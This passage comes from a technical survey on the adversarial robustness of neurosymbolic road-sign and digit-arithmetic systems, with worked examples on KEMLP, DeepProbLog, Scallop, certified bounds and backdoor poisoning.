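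$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, z \text{ and the program entail } y} P(z \mid x)$$

In words, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the concept assignments from which the answer follows. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, suggest a case small enough to work by hand, the addition of two handwritten digits from 0 to 2. Say the images show a 1 and a 2. For the first image the network gives 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and for the second 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives the probability of each pair:

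| | Second digit 0 (0.2) | Second digit 1 (0.2) | Second digit 2 (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit 0 (0.1) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| First digit 1 (0.7) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| First digit 2 (0.2) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Only 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 add up to 3, so the probability of 3 is 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46. The same method gives 0.02 for 0, 0.16 for 1, 0.24 for 2 and 0.12 for 4. The system correctly answers 3, the most probable sum.

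Semantic loss uses essentially the same calculation, and its penalty for breaking the rule "the digits add up to 3" is the negative logarithm of 0.46. The important difference for robustness is that DeepProbLog repeats the calculation for every new input, while a network trained with semantic loss uses it only during training.

The training labels can be less detailed than the network's outputs. Manhaeve and colleagues trained their digit network on pairs of images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The probability that the sum is 3 is $p_1(1)\,p_2(2) + p_1(2)\,p_2(1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's probabilities for the two images. Its derivative with respect to $p_2(2)$ is $p_1(1) = 0.7$, and with respect to $p_2(1)$ it is $p_1(2) = 0.2$. A training pair labelled "3" therefore pushes the prediction for the second image much harder towards 2 than towards 1, because the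 network already favours 1 for the first image. However, training on sums alone doesn't guarantee that the images the network classifies as 2 actually show a 2.

Now suppose that both images are blurred, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the first and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4 for the second. The sum 2 has probability 0.315 and the sum 3 only 0.285, so the system gives the wrong answer. The program still adds correctly, but the blur has changed the digit network's probabilities, and the program has no other information about the digits, so it cannot correct them.

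The main drawback of exact calculation is the amount of computation it requires. A proof is a minimal set of facts from which an answer follows, and a program can have many proofs of the same answer. The system can't simply add up their probabilities. In one of Manhaeve's examples, a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary phones if she hears it, which has probability 0.5. The two proofs that she phones have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.15. The correct probability is 0.14, because both events can happen at once and addition counts that case twice. Correcting for such overlaps is a counting problem for which nobody knows a fast general method, and the number of proofs can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

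In *Scallop* (2021), Huang, Li and colleagues proposed keeping only the $k$ most probable proofs of each fact. The system starts from the network's outputs and applies the rules one step at a time. When a rule joins two facts that each have three proofs, it produces up to nine combinations. Scallop ranks these by probability and keeps only the top $k$ for the next step. At the end it does the overlap calculation on at most $k$ proofs per answer. The error in an answer's probability is at most the total probability of the dropped proofs. On one question about a photograph that also needed facts from a knowledge graph, the exact method generated 2,619 proofs and took 14 minutes. With $k = 3$, there were 39 proofs and Scallop took half a second.

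Training repeats this calculation for every example, so the savings add up. In *Scallop*, which describes a later version of the language, Li, Huang and Naik (2023) report that one pass through the training data for sums of two digits took DeepProbLog about six hours and Scallop 72 seconds with $k = 3$. For sums of four digits, Scallop took 77 seconds with $k = 3$ and 72 minutes with $k = 10$, while DeepProbLog needed 40 days for about a quarter of the data. They suggest $k = 3$ as a good choice in most cases.

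Huang and colleagues justify dropping proofs by arguing that a trained network usually gives the right reading far more probability than the others. Blur weakens that assumption. The table shows the results for the blurred digits as $k$ falls. Each sum here has at most three proofs, so $k = 3$ is exact.

| Sum | Exact ($k = 3$) | $k = 2$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
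| 1 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.140 |
| 2 | **0.315** | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.285 | **0.285** | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | **0.200** |

The answer changes with every value of $k$, and $k = 2$ gives the right one only by luck. These numbers are contrived, and Richards and colleagues found that the choice of $k$ at prediction time made little or no difference to robustness on many tasks. Testing the chosen $k$ on changed inputs as well as clean ones would still be sensible, particularly because Huang and colleagues recommend lowering $k$ after training.

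An expert chooses the concepts and writes the program, which can be short. Li and colleagues needed between 2 and 51 lines for each of eight tasks, ranging from adding digits to answering questions about pictures. When they checked the concepts by hand, they found that most errors came from the networks. In a task about family relations, for example, the language model extracted only 84.7% of the relations correctly. An extra rule can sometimes help with such errors. In a maze game, they found that the constraint "there should be no more than one goal" made the system more robust.

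### Rules that weigh several detectors

In the pipeline just described, the image affects the answer only through the concepts. Gürel and colleagues' road-sign system has several routes from image to answer, because the image goes both to a main classifier and to separate detectors, such as one for octagons. Rules connect the outputs, each rule has a weight that sets how much it counts, and probabilistic inference finds the sign with the most support overall. If the main classifier outputs "speed limit" but the octagon detector detects an octagon, the rules and their weights determine which output prevails.

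Every detector receives the changed image, but the change may not affect them all equally. Stickers may not affect the outline detector, but thick fog would probably weaken all the detectors, leaving the rules with less reliable evidence. The rules apply to every prediction, and because they are soft, one wrong detector doesn't necessarily determine the answer.

This approach mostly requires extra labels and models. Each detector needs training data for its own property, unless it uses hand-designed image processing, and the designer also needs data to set the weights. An expert has to choose properties that distinguish the classes likely to be confused. At prediction time, the system runs several models for each image. Inference over a handful of yes-or-no outputs adds little computation to that, but inference over hundreds of connected outputs would add a lot.

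### An ontology that checks a finished prediction

An ontology can also check the network's output without changing the network, as in the consistency check that can reject a speed-limit label for an octagonal sign. Herron and colleagues also describe this check for a system that detects relationships between objects in photographs, such as a person wearing a jacket. An ontology in which only people and animals can wear things would reject "surfboard wears jacket". The reasoning can be fast because the knowledge graph needs to hold only a few facts at a time.

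When the check rejects a prediction, a simple fix is to use the network's next most probable answer that passes. For example, if a network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.35 for a sign that another detector has recorded as an octagon, the system rejects "speed limit" and outputs "stop". A more cautious design would pass the case to a person or slow the car down. The choice affects how a tester should score the system, because one that rejects every difficult input makes few errors but also gives few answers.

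The consistency check needs at least two pieces of information that can conflict, so a wrong "speed limit" label passes if it is the only information available. A missing fact doesn't count as a conflict either, because OWL, the standard ontology language, treats anything the graph doesn't record as unknown. If snow hides the sign's outline and no detector reports a shape, the wrong label still passes.

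*Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge* (Cima, Console and Papi, 2026) develops the theory of a related design called a hybrid knowledge base. In this design, classifiers supply facts that a person would enter in an ordinary knowledge graph, such as that a patient is diabetic. The designer assigns one classifier to each class in the ontology and one to each relation, such as "can donate blood to". Users can then ask questions that draw on all the classifiers together, while the ontology rules out impossible combinations.

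In the framework's example, separate classifiers identify diabetic, male and pregnant patients, and an axiom states that pregnant patients cannot be male. If a record is classified as both male and pregnant, the framework treats it as impossible and discards it. It doesn't determine which classifier was wrong, so a correct classification is discarded along with the incorrect one. The framework discards as few records as it can, and it assumes that the ontology contains no errors.

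The toy classifiers in the paper show how easily a changed input can get past the axiom. They use measurements coded 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high, along with the number of blood-group antigens (0 to 2), and have no medical meaning:

$$\text{male if } 3 \times \text{BMI} + \text{haemoglobin} \ge 5$$

$$\text{pregnant if } -\text{BMI} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{antigens} + \text{glucose} \ge 2.5$$

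A patient with a BMI of 0 and a value of 2 for everything else scores 3 on the second formula and 2 on the first, so the system classifies her as pregnant and not male. Both classifiers use BMI, so a single error in it can change both results. If a clerk enters her BMI as 2, the scores become 1 and 8, and the system classifies her as male and not pregnant. Both new classifications are wrong, but they are consistent with the axiom. No possible record satisfies both formulas, so checking the axiom never detects an error in this example.

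Separate inputs would help only with some errors. If the "pregnant" classifier wrongly outputs yes for a man and the "male" classifier is still right, the two outputs violate the axiom, which reveals the error. If the "pregnant" classifier wrongly outputs no for a pregnant woman, the axiom doesn't reveal the error, because it allows women who aren't pregnant.

Checking one patient against this axiom takes two classifier runs and a comparison. Questions about the whole knowledge base are much harder because they cover every possible record. Cima and colleagues show that deciding whether any record can satisfy the axioms is NP-complete when the classifiers are neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Answering general questions is harder still, and provably has no efficient general method, though that problem is also NP-complete if the axioms concern only classes and not relations.

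A simple check on a finished prediction requires no labels beyond the network's usual ones. It can require considerable expert work, though, because somebody has to build an ontology that covers the images. Herron and colleagues used free editing software to design one for everyday photographs. They made two versions of its class hierarchy, one based on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They consider the scarcity of image collections with matching ontologies an obstacle to research.

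### Matching the placement to the change

A designer can put symbolic components in more than one place. Li and colleagues used rules about family relations as a training penalty in a system that also had a fixed program, and Herron and colleagues propose using one ontology both to guide training and to filter predictions. Designers should first consider how the system's data is likely to change, then choose where to put the symbolic component.

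A fixed program handles changes in the structure of a problem well. Manhaeve's digit network can add longer numbers without further training, and the program for the maze game also works on larger mazes. A fixed program helps much less with distorted images, because the distortion changes the concepts that the program receives. Weighing several detectors looks more promising for such images, provided that the distortion leaves at least one detector unaffected.

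By contrast, moving to a country with different signs makes the knowledge itself wrong. The last column of the table gives the work needed in that case. The other columns follow from how each design works, and measurements are needed to show whether a real system achieves those results.

| Placement | Change it could in principle resist | Change it would probably miss | If the rules themselves change |
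|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | Conditions covered by unlabelled training images | Anything first met in use; attacks on the network | Retrain the network |
| Concepts, then a fixed program | More objects, new arrangements or longer chains of reasoning | Blur, noise or attacks that alter the concepts | Edit the program; retrain if it needs new concepts |
| Rules over several detectors | Local damage or an attack that spares some detectors | Fog or an attack that affects all the detectors | Edit the rules and reset their weights |
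| Ontology check on the prediction | Changes that lead to an impossible combination of facts | Changes that lead to a wrong but possible answer | Edit the ontology |

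## When rules over several detectors correct a wrong prediction

To correct a wrong prediction, a system needs evidence about the answer that the change to the input hasn't corrupted, and a rule that connects this evidence to the answer. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a cat detector and an animal detector are given the same picture, and a rule states that every cat is an animal. If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that the first network outputs "cat", the second may well still output "not an animal". These outputs break the rule, so the system can lower its confidence in "cat". To succeed, the attacker has to make both networks give wrong outputs that fit the rule.

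### How KEMLP combines rules and detectors

Gürel and colleagues call their road-sign system KEMLP, short for Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline. Take stop signs as the example, with two possible answers: $o = 1$ for "stop sign" and $o = 0$ for anything else. The main classifier outputs $s_*$, which is also 1 or 0. The extra detectors are of two types. A permissive detector looks for a property that is sufficient for the answer, so its rule is $s_i \Rightarrow o$. A preventative detector looks for a necessary property, so its rule is $o \Rightarrow s_j$. The system then computes

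$$P(o \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

$\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The $w$ terms are weights, and $b_o$ is a bias towards one answer. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

Suppose the main classifier mistakes a rectangular speed-limit sign for a stop sign. Its weight is 2. A preventative octagon detector with weight 3 finds no octagon, and the bias is zero. (These weights are invented.)

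| | Points for "stop sign" | Points for "not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Main classifier outputs "stop sign" | 2 | 0 |
| Octagon is necessary, but the detector finds none | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

The probability of "stop sign" is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^3) \approx 0.27$, so the system rejects the label. Without the octagon detector, the probability would be 0.88.

We can now add a permissive detector for the word "STOP", with weight 4, that doesn't find the word. Its rule, "if the word is there, it is a stop sign", is true under both answers because the first part is false. Both totals therefore rise by 4, and the probability stays at 0.27. Any permissive detector that doesn't find its property leaves the probability unchanged. So does a preventative detector that finds its property, since an octagon is compatible with both answers under that rule.

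Subtracting one total from the other makes this asymmetry explicit:

$$\log \frac{P(o=1)}{P(o=0)} = b + w_*(2s_* - 1) + \sum_i w_i s_i - \sum_j w_j (1 - s_j)$$

where $b = b_1 - b_0$. A permissive detector can only raise the probability of its sign, and a preventative one can only lower it. In the case of Eykholt's stickers, where the main classifier misses a real stop sign, a preventative octagon detector leaves the probability of "stop sign" at 0.12, while a permissive one with weight 3 raises it to 0.73.

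Gürel and colleagues fit the weights to data. The main classifier is almost perfect on clean images, so training on those alone gives it such a large weight that the other detectors never overrule it. To prevent this, they randomly flip its output in some of the training examples. The share they flip reflects how often a designer expects the main classifier to fail, but nobody knows the actual failure rate in advance.

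### What the theorem requires

The theory describes each detector by two rates. The truth rate $\alpha$ is how often it pushes towards the right answer when it should, which for a permissive octagon detector is the share of stop signs on which it finds an octagon. The false rate $\epsilon$ is how often it pushes the wrong way, here the share of other signs on which it finds one.

Besides assuming independent errors given the true class, Gürel and colleagues assume that the main classifier is equally likely to err on either class. On top of this, the detectors' truth rates must exceed their false rates by enough, on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. In their simplest case, there are $n$ detectors of each type with identical rates and the classes are balanced. The main classifier is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. Then

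$$\text{weighted accuracy} \ge 1 - \exp\big(-n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2\big)$$

The exponent in the paper is twice as large, apparently because its proof counts $n$ detector outputs instead of $2n$. Accuracy still approaches 100% as $n$ grows, but more slowly than the paper's formula implies. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the corrected formula guarantees 83% accuracy for five detectors of each type and 97% for ten.

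Another theorem gives a condition under which the hybrid is certain to beat its main classifier. If $A$ is the main classifier's weighted accuracy and $A_D$ its accuracy on one kind of input (clean or attacked), the condition is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(A_D - \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum \alpha - \sum \epsilon\Big) > \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1} \log \frac{1}{1-A}}$$

Here the truth rates come from one type of detector and the false rates from the other. The condition must also hold with the two types swapped, and in both cases it must hold on clean and attacked inputs.

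The condition is hard to meet. The road-sign system has one permissive and one preventative rule for each sign, so $n = 1$. Even with perfect detectors, the inequality then holds only if the main classifier's weighted accuracy is below 4%. If a classifier scores 100% on clean inputs and 5% on attacked ones, with equal numbers of both, meeting the condition would take seven detectors of each type with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the hybrid can still do better without meeting it. But the theorem doesn't explain the gains on road signs, so the evidence for the system has to come from the experiments.

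Independence is the harder assumption to defend. It fails when the detectors tend to make errors on the same images. Fog that makes every detector less accurate doesn't by itself violate it, because the theory allows different error rates on changed inputs. Suppose three detectors, each right on 75% of foggy images, decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 84% of the time. But suppose instead that half the images have light fog, in which every detector is right, and half have thick fog, in which every detector guesses and is right half the time. Each detector is still right on 75% of the images overall, but the vote is also right on only 75%, and adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't improve it.

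An attacker can produce the same pattern on purpose by choosing a change that fools several detectors at once. How much robustness a hybrid gains therefore depends on which detectors the attack targets.

### What KEMLP achieved on road signs

Gürel and colleagues used 12 types of German traffic sign, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images. They combined the main classifier with 18 other models, most of which identify borders, such as an octagon, or contents, such as an arrow. Before an image reaches these models, older software that uses no neural network removes most of it. GrabCut, a method for separating an object from its background, isolates the sign. The border models then receive only the border pixels, and the content models receive only the outlines of the symbols or digits. The researchers trained the permissive models to avoid false alarms and the preventative ones to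 avoid missing a border.

For comparison, they used adversarial training at several budgets and a defence called DOA, which trains a network on images partly covered by patches designed to fool it. They also built a hybrid around each of these networks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the plain network and for one adversarially trained with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

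| Test | Plain network | Hybrid around it | Adversarially trained network | Hybrid around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| Stickers on 40 stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 90.0 |
| 8-step attack on the main classifier | 43.1 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| 8-step attack on an imitation of the whole system | 60.5 | 76.2 | 87.1 | 89.4 |
| Fog optimised against the main classifier | 59.7 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 76.6 |
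| Ordinary fog | 76.2 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 67.4 |
| Changed contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| Changed brightness | 85.5 | 89.6 | 78.5 | 85.9 |

When the attack targets the main classifier, adding rules and detectors to the plain network works exactly as well as adversarial training, and it lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 5.7 for adversarial training. Combining the two works better still. However, the attack in that test did not target the other 18 models. The researchers didn't attack the complete system directly because some of those models contain steps that standard attack methods can't compute gradients through.

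The attack images were made against a single network trained to imitate the system's outputs, then tried on the real system. Under this attack, the adversarially trained network alone beat the plain network with rules by 11 points, and adding rules to the adversarially trained network gained only 2 points. Against the largest perturbations, of up to 32 steps, the rules slightly lowered the accuracy of the two networks trained with the largest budgets.

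The results for the two kinds of fog fit the redundancy argument well. The hybrid gains 17 points over the plain network in fog optimised against the main classifier, but only 2 points in ordinary fog. Ordinary fog isn't aimed at a particular model, so it presumably obscures the borders and symbols about as much as the whole sign. The gain is 15 points when the contrast changes, perhaps because outlines stay visible.

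Against the stickers, one purely learned defence did about as well as the hybrid. The hybrid built around the plain network recognised 35 of the 40 stop signs, and the better DOA network recognised 36 without rules. A hybrid built around that DOA network recognised all 40. The researchers added these stickers to the photographs digitally, so the test did not cover changes in distance or angle.

The hybrid around the plain network is more accurate overall, according to the weighted-accuracy formula, if attackers alter at least one image in 27 with the 8-step attack on the main classifier. The hybrid is more accurate under ordinary fog only if more than a third of all images are foggy.

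Two reporting choices make the hybrid look better. The researchers tried 11 values for the share of flipped training outputs and reported results using the best value for each kind of test: 0.8 for attacks on the main classifier, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for corruptions. A car on the road has to use one value for everything, but they report that a fixed value of 0.5 gave consistent improvements across 46 kinds of attack and corruption. They also tested 15 corruptions but reported results only for the three that lowered the plain network's accuracy by more than 10 points. On the other 12, there was less lost accuracy for the hybrid to recover, and it could have reduced accuracy, as it did on clean images.

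### Tolerating a misread concept

KEMLP has a main classifier that the rules correct. A system that works only from concepts has no such second route, but it can still correct itself if the concepts overlap enough. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, analyse a hybrid of this type. A set of networks, the attribute recogniser, predicts concepts such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products that stores a joint probability distribution, supplies the probability of each class given the concepts. If $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ is a combination of concept values, then

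$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(z_k \mid x)$$

DeepProbLog's calculation has the same form, except that its program makes $P(y \mid z)$ either 0 or 1. Here the circuit learns those probabilities from labelled examples, so nobody has to write the rules.

Chen and Zhao prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the answer. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If an attack can move the distribution for concept $k$ by at most $\delta_k$ on average, it can move the distribution over classes by at most

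$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K$$

If the probabilities of three concepts can each change by up to 0.1, the class probabilities can change by at most 0.3. The bound doesn't depend on the circuit, because averaging over fixed conditional probabilities can't magnify a difference. The proof assumes that the concepts are independent given the image.

Chen and Zhao conclude that adding the circuit does not make the system less robust. This is an advantage over a final layer that can amplify small errors. But the bound does not guarantee that the circuit will correct errors, so if the recogniser is fragile, the whole system may be just as fragile.

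Their robust variant adds correction by borrowing the logic of error-correcting codes. Suppose an attack makes the colour of a no-entry sign look blue. No real sign has that combination of blue, circle and slash, so the original system gets little guidance from it. The variant assigns the combination to the nearest class that does exist. To find out how many wrong concepts it can tolerate, count the concepts on which two classes differ, and let $d$ be the smallest such count for any pair of classes. The variant tolerates

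$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong concepts, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the small traffic-sign ontology, stop signs differ from each of the others in shape, colour and symbol. But yield and speed-limit signs are both white with a red border, so they differ only in shape and symbol. That makes $d = 2$ and $r = 0$. If the system misreads a yield sign's triangle as a circle, it has a white circle with a red border and no symbol. This is one change away from a yield sign and one change away from a speed-limit sign. The system can tell that something is wrong but not what.

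If we drop yield signs from the ontology, the remaining three classes differ in all three concepts, so $d = 3$ and $r = 1$. A red circle with the word "STOP" is then one change away from a stop sign and at least two from the others, so the system can correct it to a stop sign.

A system for real roads can't drop yield signs, but it can add a concept, such as the number of corners: eight for stop, three for yield, none for speed limit and four for priority road. This also makes $d = 3$, so a yield sign with a misread shape is again closest to "yield". But it works only if the detector that counts corners doesn't fail together with the shape detector. Chen and Zhao mention that repeating an existing concept in the annotations also increases $d$. If the second copy comes from the same evidence, one misreading makes both copies wrong, and the larger $d$ offers no real protection.

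The variant's final calculation replaces individual combinations with neighbourhoods. Let $V_c$ be the combinations that commonly occur for class $c$, and let $N(c, r)$ be those combinations plus any uncommon ones within $r$ changes of them. The score for class $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P\big(z \in N(c, r) \mid x\big) \sum_{z \in V_c} P(y \mid z)$$

An attack that moves probability within one neighbourhood does not change the score. The calculation is also faster than the original because the circuit has to process only the common combinations.

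### Tests of the robust variant

Chen and Zhao built four image collections and attacked the attribute recogniser, usually one concept at a time. They compared the original system and the robust variant with two other concept-based models, one that ends in a linear layer and one that learns logical rules. All four systems scored at least 98.5% on clean images in every collection.

The system had to predict the sum of five digits shown in images. The attacker could shift every pixel by up to 28 steps, which reduced accuracy on the attacked digit almost to zero. Under this attack, the original system got fewer than 40% of the sums right, while the robust variant got more than 80%. The variant's lead was largest when at most $r$ digits were attacked, where $r$ was 2 for this collection. The lead shrank when more were attacked, as the theory predicts.

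The digit collections are unusually favourable, though. Five digits can form 100,000 combinations, and Chen and Zhao allowed only ten. No two of these share a digit in any position, so any one digit determines the other four. The system is in effect voting among five readings of one label. In ordinary digit addition, every combination is possible and changing one digit changes the sum, so $d = 1$ and the method can't correct anything.

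Chen and Zhao also varied the tolerance $r$ on these images and found that accuracy under attack was highest at the value given by the formula. When they set $r$ to 5, so that every neighbourhood covered all combinations, the system was 29.9% accurate with or without the attack. Three of the ten permitted combinations add up to 26, so the system was presumably answering "26" every time, which would make it immune to attack but usually wrong.

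On artificial face images, the robust variant did no better than the original system, though both withstood the attacks well. The traffic-sign result is more discouraging. The full German collection has $d = 1$, so Chen and Zhao selected 29 of its 43 sign types and merged them into four groups to reach $d = 3$. One group contains every speed limit from 20 to 120, so the system can no longer tell a limit of 50 from one of 80. Even with these changes, the robust variant did about as well as the original, and both lost their lead over the other models as the attacks grew stronger.

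This happened because attacking one concept also damaged the others. In this collection every diamond-shaped sign is also white, so a network trained to detect white can learn to detect diamonds. An attack on shape then makes the colour prediction wrong too, and the number of wrong concepts exceeds $r$. Each concept had its own network, but separate networks trained on the same images can still rely on the same cue, so a designer shouldn't count them as independent evidence without testing them. Adversarial training of the recogniser weakened this effect and made both versions more robust, and both then outperformed the other models at every attack strength.

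### Proving that an answer cannot change

Certified robustness means proving that no input change within a stated budget can move the output by more than a stated amount, rather than testing the system against one particular attack. Yang and colleagues split the proof for a hybrid into two parts. They first bound how far a change to the input can move each detector's probability, then use those bounds to limit how far the final answer can move.

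The octagon example is small enough to certify by hand. Keep the weights of 2 and 3, and assume the worst about the main classifier: the attacker can make it output "stop sign" with certainty. Let $p$ be the highest probability of "octagon" that the attacker can get from the octagon detector. The final probability of "stop sign" is then at most

$$0.88\,p + 0.27\,(1 - p)$$

which is below one half as long as $p$ is below about 0.38. A designer who can prove that limit for the octagon detector needs no proof at all about the main classifier. If the limit is higher, the guarantee disappears.

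Real systems have many connected rules. Yang and colleagues use Markov logic networks, a general way of attaching weights to logical rules, and prove that certifying them is at least as hard as exact probabilistic inference, which also slows DeepProbLog. They found workable bounds by using the mathematical form of these models. In a test on images of primates, where the rules came from a hierarchy of species, they report certified robustness above 50% when an attacker perturbs half the detectors within a limit of 0.5 under the $p = 2$ norm.

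They also report almost 100% on extracting facts from stock-market news with every detector under attack. In that test, the limit of 0.5 is on how far the attacker can move each detector's confidence. The guarantee therefore covers only the reasoning, and a user would still need a separate proof that altered text can't move any detector's confidence further than that.

*CARE* (2022) extends the approach to larger problems by approximating exact inference with a graph neural network. In one task, reading words from images, the rules record the position of each letter in each known word. A word list provides useful redundancy because a reader who misses one letter can often infer it from the rest. *CARE* reports significantly higher certified robustness than earlier certified defences on large image collections and on detecting malicious PDF files. According to Chen and Zhao, COLEP (2024) uses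 probabilistic circuits for the same purpose. None of these guarantees covers errors in the rules.

### Rules or extra detectors?

KEMLP adds 18 models and a set of rules together, so its results can't show whether the models or the rules account for the improvement. The log-odds formula suggests that it was mostly the models. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such sums to data, could learn the same weights without any rules. The rules specify which detectors count for or against each sign, so the system doesn't have to learn these connections, but a learned combination of the same detectors could make any decision that the rules allow.

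In the paper's images, GrabCut and the edge-detection software still extract recognisable borders and symbols from attacked signs that fool the main classifier. An ordinary ensemble that included networks trained on those extracts might therefore get much of the same benefit without the rules. The direct test would be to keep all 18 models and replace the rules with a learned combination. Any fair comparison needs this control, but Gürel and colleagues don't report it. Varying the number of rules wouldn't show whether the rules themselves help if each new rule also adds a detector.

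Chen and Zhao's experiment separates the two more clearly. Their original system and their robust variant use the same trained networks and the same circuit, and differ only in the final calculation. The variant's large gains on digits must therefore come from how it uses information about which combinations occur. On faces and traffic signs, this information added almost nothing. Their comparison with the linear-layer model is less informative, because that model differs in its concept networks' training objective as well as its final layer.

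Explicit knowledge may matter most before training begins. The rule that stop signs are octagonal gave Gürel and colleagues a reason to build an octagon detector and show it only the sign's border. Someone adding more networks to an ensemble would have had no particular reason to do that, and copies of the main classifier trained on whole images would probably have shared many of its weaknesses.

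## When rules spread an error or fail to catch it

A rule that links two predictions can carry an error from one to the other. Teso gives an example with two handwritten digits from 1 to 4 and the rule that they add up to 5. The images show a 1 and a 4. The network recognises the 1 easily, but the other image is so unclear that the network rates 4 as only slightly more likely than the other digits. An attacker then alters the image of the 1 so that the network reads it as a 2.

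| Probability of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image of the 1 after the attack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Image of the 4 | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.251 |

Without the rule, the system takes the most probable digit for each image. With the rule, it multiplies the probabilities for each pair, drops the pairs that don't add up to 5 and rescales the rest. Before the attack, (1, 4) gets 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.226, (2, 3) gets 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.025, and the other two permitted pairs get zero. Both versions answer (1, 4), and the rule raises the probability of that answer from 23% to 90%.

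After the attack, the version without the rule answers (2, 4), which has one digit wrong. With the rule, (1, 4) gets 0.025 and (2, 3) gets 0.225, so the system answers (2, 3) with 90% confidence. Both digits are wrong, even though the attack changed only the first image and the rule is true. The digits also add up to 5, so a later consistency check would pass the answer.

The unclear second image is essential to this result. Write $p_3$ and $p_4$ for the probabilities that the network gives to 3 and 4 on that image. The constrained system returns to the right answer when

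$$0.1 \times p_4 > 0.9 \times p_3, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{p_4}{p_3} > 9$$

With $p_4 = 0.85$ and $p_3 = 0.10$, the constrained version still answers (2, 3). With 0.88 and 0.08, it answers (1, 4), correcting the attacked digit that the unconstrained version still gets wrong. So the same rule can spread an error or repair it, depending on which network is more confident. If an attack makes the network favour 2 over 1 by 999 to 1, the prediction for the clean image must favour 4 over 3 by more than that for the rule to correct the error. Networks are often very confident about clean digits, but attackers can produce high confidence too. KEMLP limits this problem because each detector contributes a fixed weight to the answer, however confident it is.

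Teso proposes making the whole model robust, including any probability tables that connect the predictions. Protecting one network isn't enough, because an attacker can attack another and the error will still spread. He suggests adding constraints to adversarial training that keep the probabilities of competing answers well apart, and expects this to be computationally hard. He also warns that attackers who know the rules may be able to exploit them. In the example, an attacker can make the model misread the 4 by altering only the 1.

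An easier precaution is to compare the system's answers with and without the rule. Without the rule, the answer is (2, 4), which adds up to 6, so the system could report a conflict instead of changing the answer to fit the rule. This check could also raise false alarms, because when an image is as unclear as this 4, a tiny harmless change could make 3 the most probable digit and trigger the same warning. The example doesn't show how often errors spread, because Teso chose the numbers to show that they can spread.

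### Wrong answers that the rules allow

Rules can't catch a wrong answer that is consistent with them. Corallo and colleagues measured how much this matters when an attacker tampers with some of the training data. The resulting model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in an image, then gives the answer the attacker chose. They compared a plain network with DeepProbLog, which adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that lead to an answer. Both systems had the same image-processing layers, data and training, so only the last step differed.

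In the two arithmetic tasks, the system receives an image of one digit and a known number from 0 to 9, and has to add or multiply them. The attacker can alter the image but not the known number. Let $z$ be the digit that the network reports, $c$ the known number (or, in general, the trusted context) and $K(z, c)$ the answer that the program computes. The reachability of an answer $y_t$ is

$$R(y_t) = \max_z \; \Pr_c\big[K(z, c) = y_t\big]$$

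Reachability is the largest share of contexts in which an attacker can get the answer they want under the rules by choosing one concept for the trigger to make the network report every time. If the attacker wants a sum of 9, a trigger that makes the network report 5 succeeds only when the known number is 4. Every other digit also works with just one known number, so reachability is about 0.1. In multiplication, a trigger that makes the network report 0 always gives a product of 0. A product of 13 is impossible because no two digits multiply to 13.

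The measured success rates follow these limits closely. The table leaves out one of the four attacks tested, which failed on arithmetic even against the plain network.

| Task | Attacker's answer | Reachability | Success against plain network | Success against hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9 | 0.11 | 86–100% | 10% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 1.00 | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 0.10 | 80–90% | 7–10% |
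| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 60–89% | 0% |
| Clothing | bag | 0.81 | 99–100% | 80–82% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 0.61 | 98–99% | 58–59% |
| Driving | go forward | 1.00 | 51–98% | 59–97% |
| Driving | go forward and stop | 0 | 42–100% | 0% |

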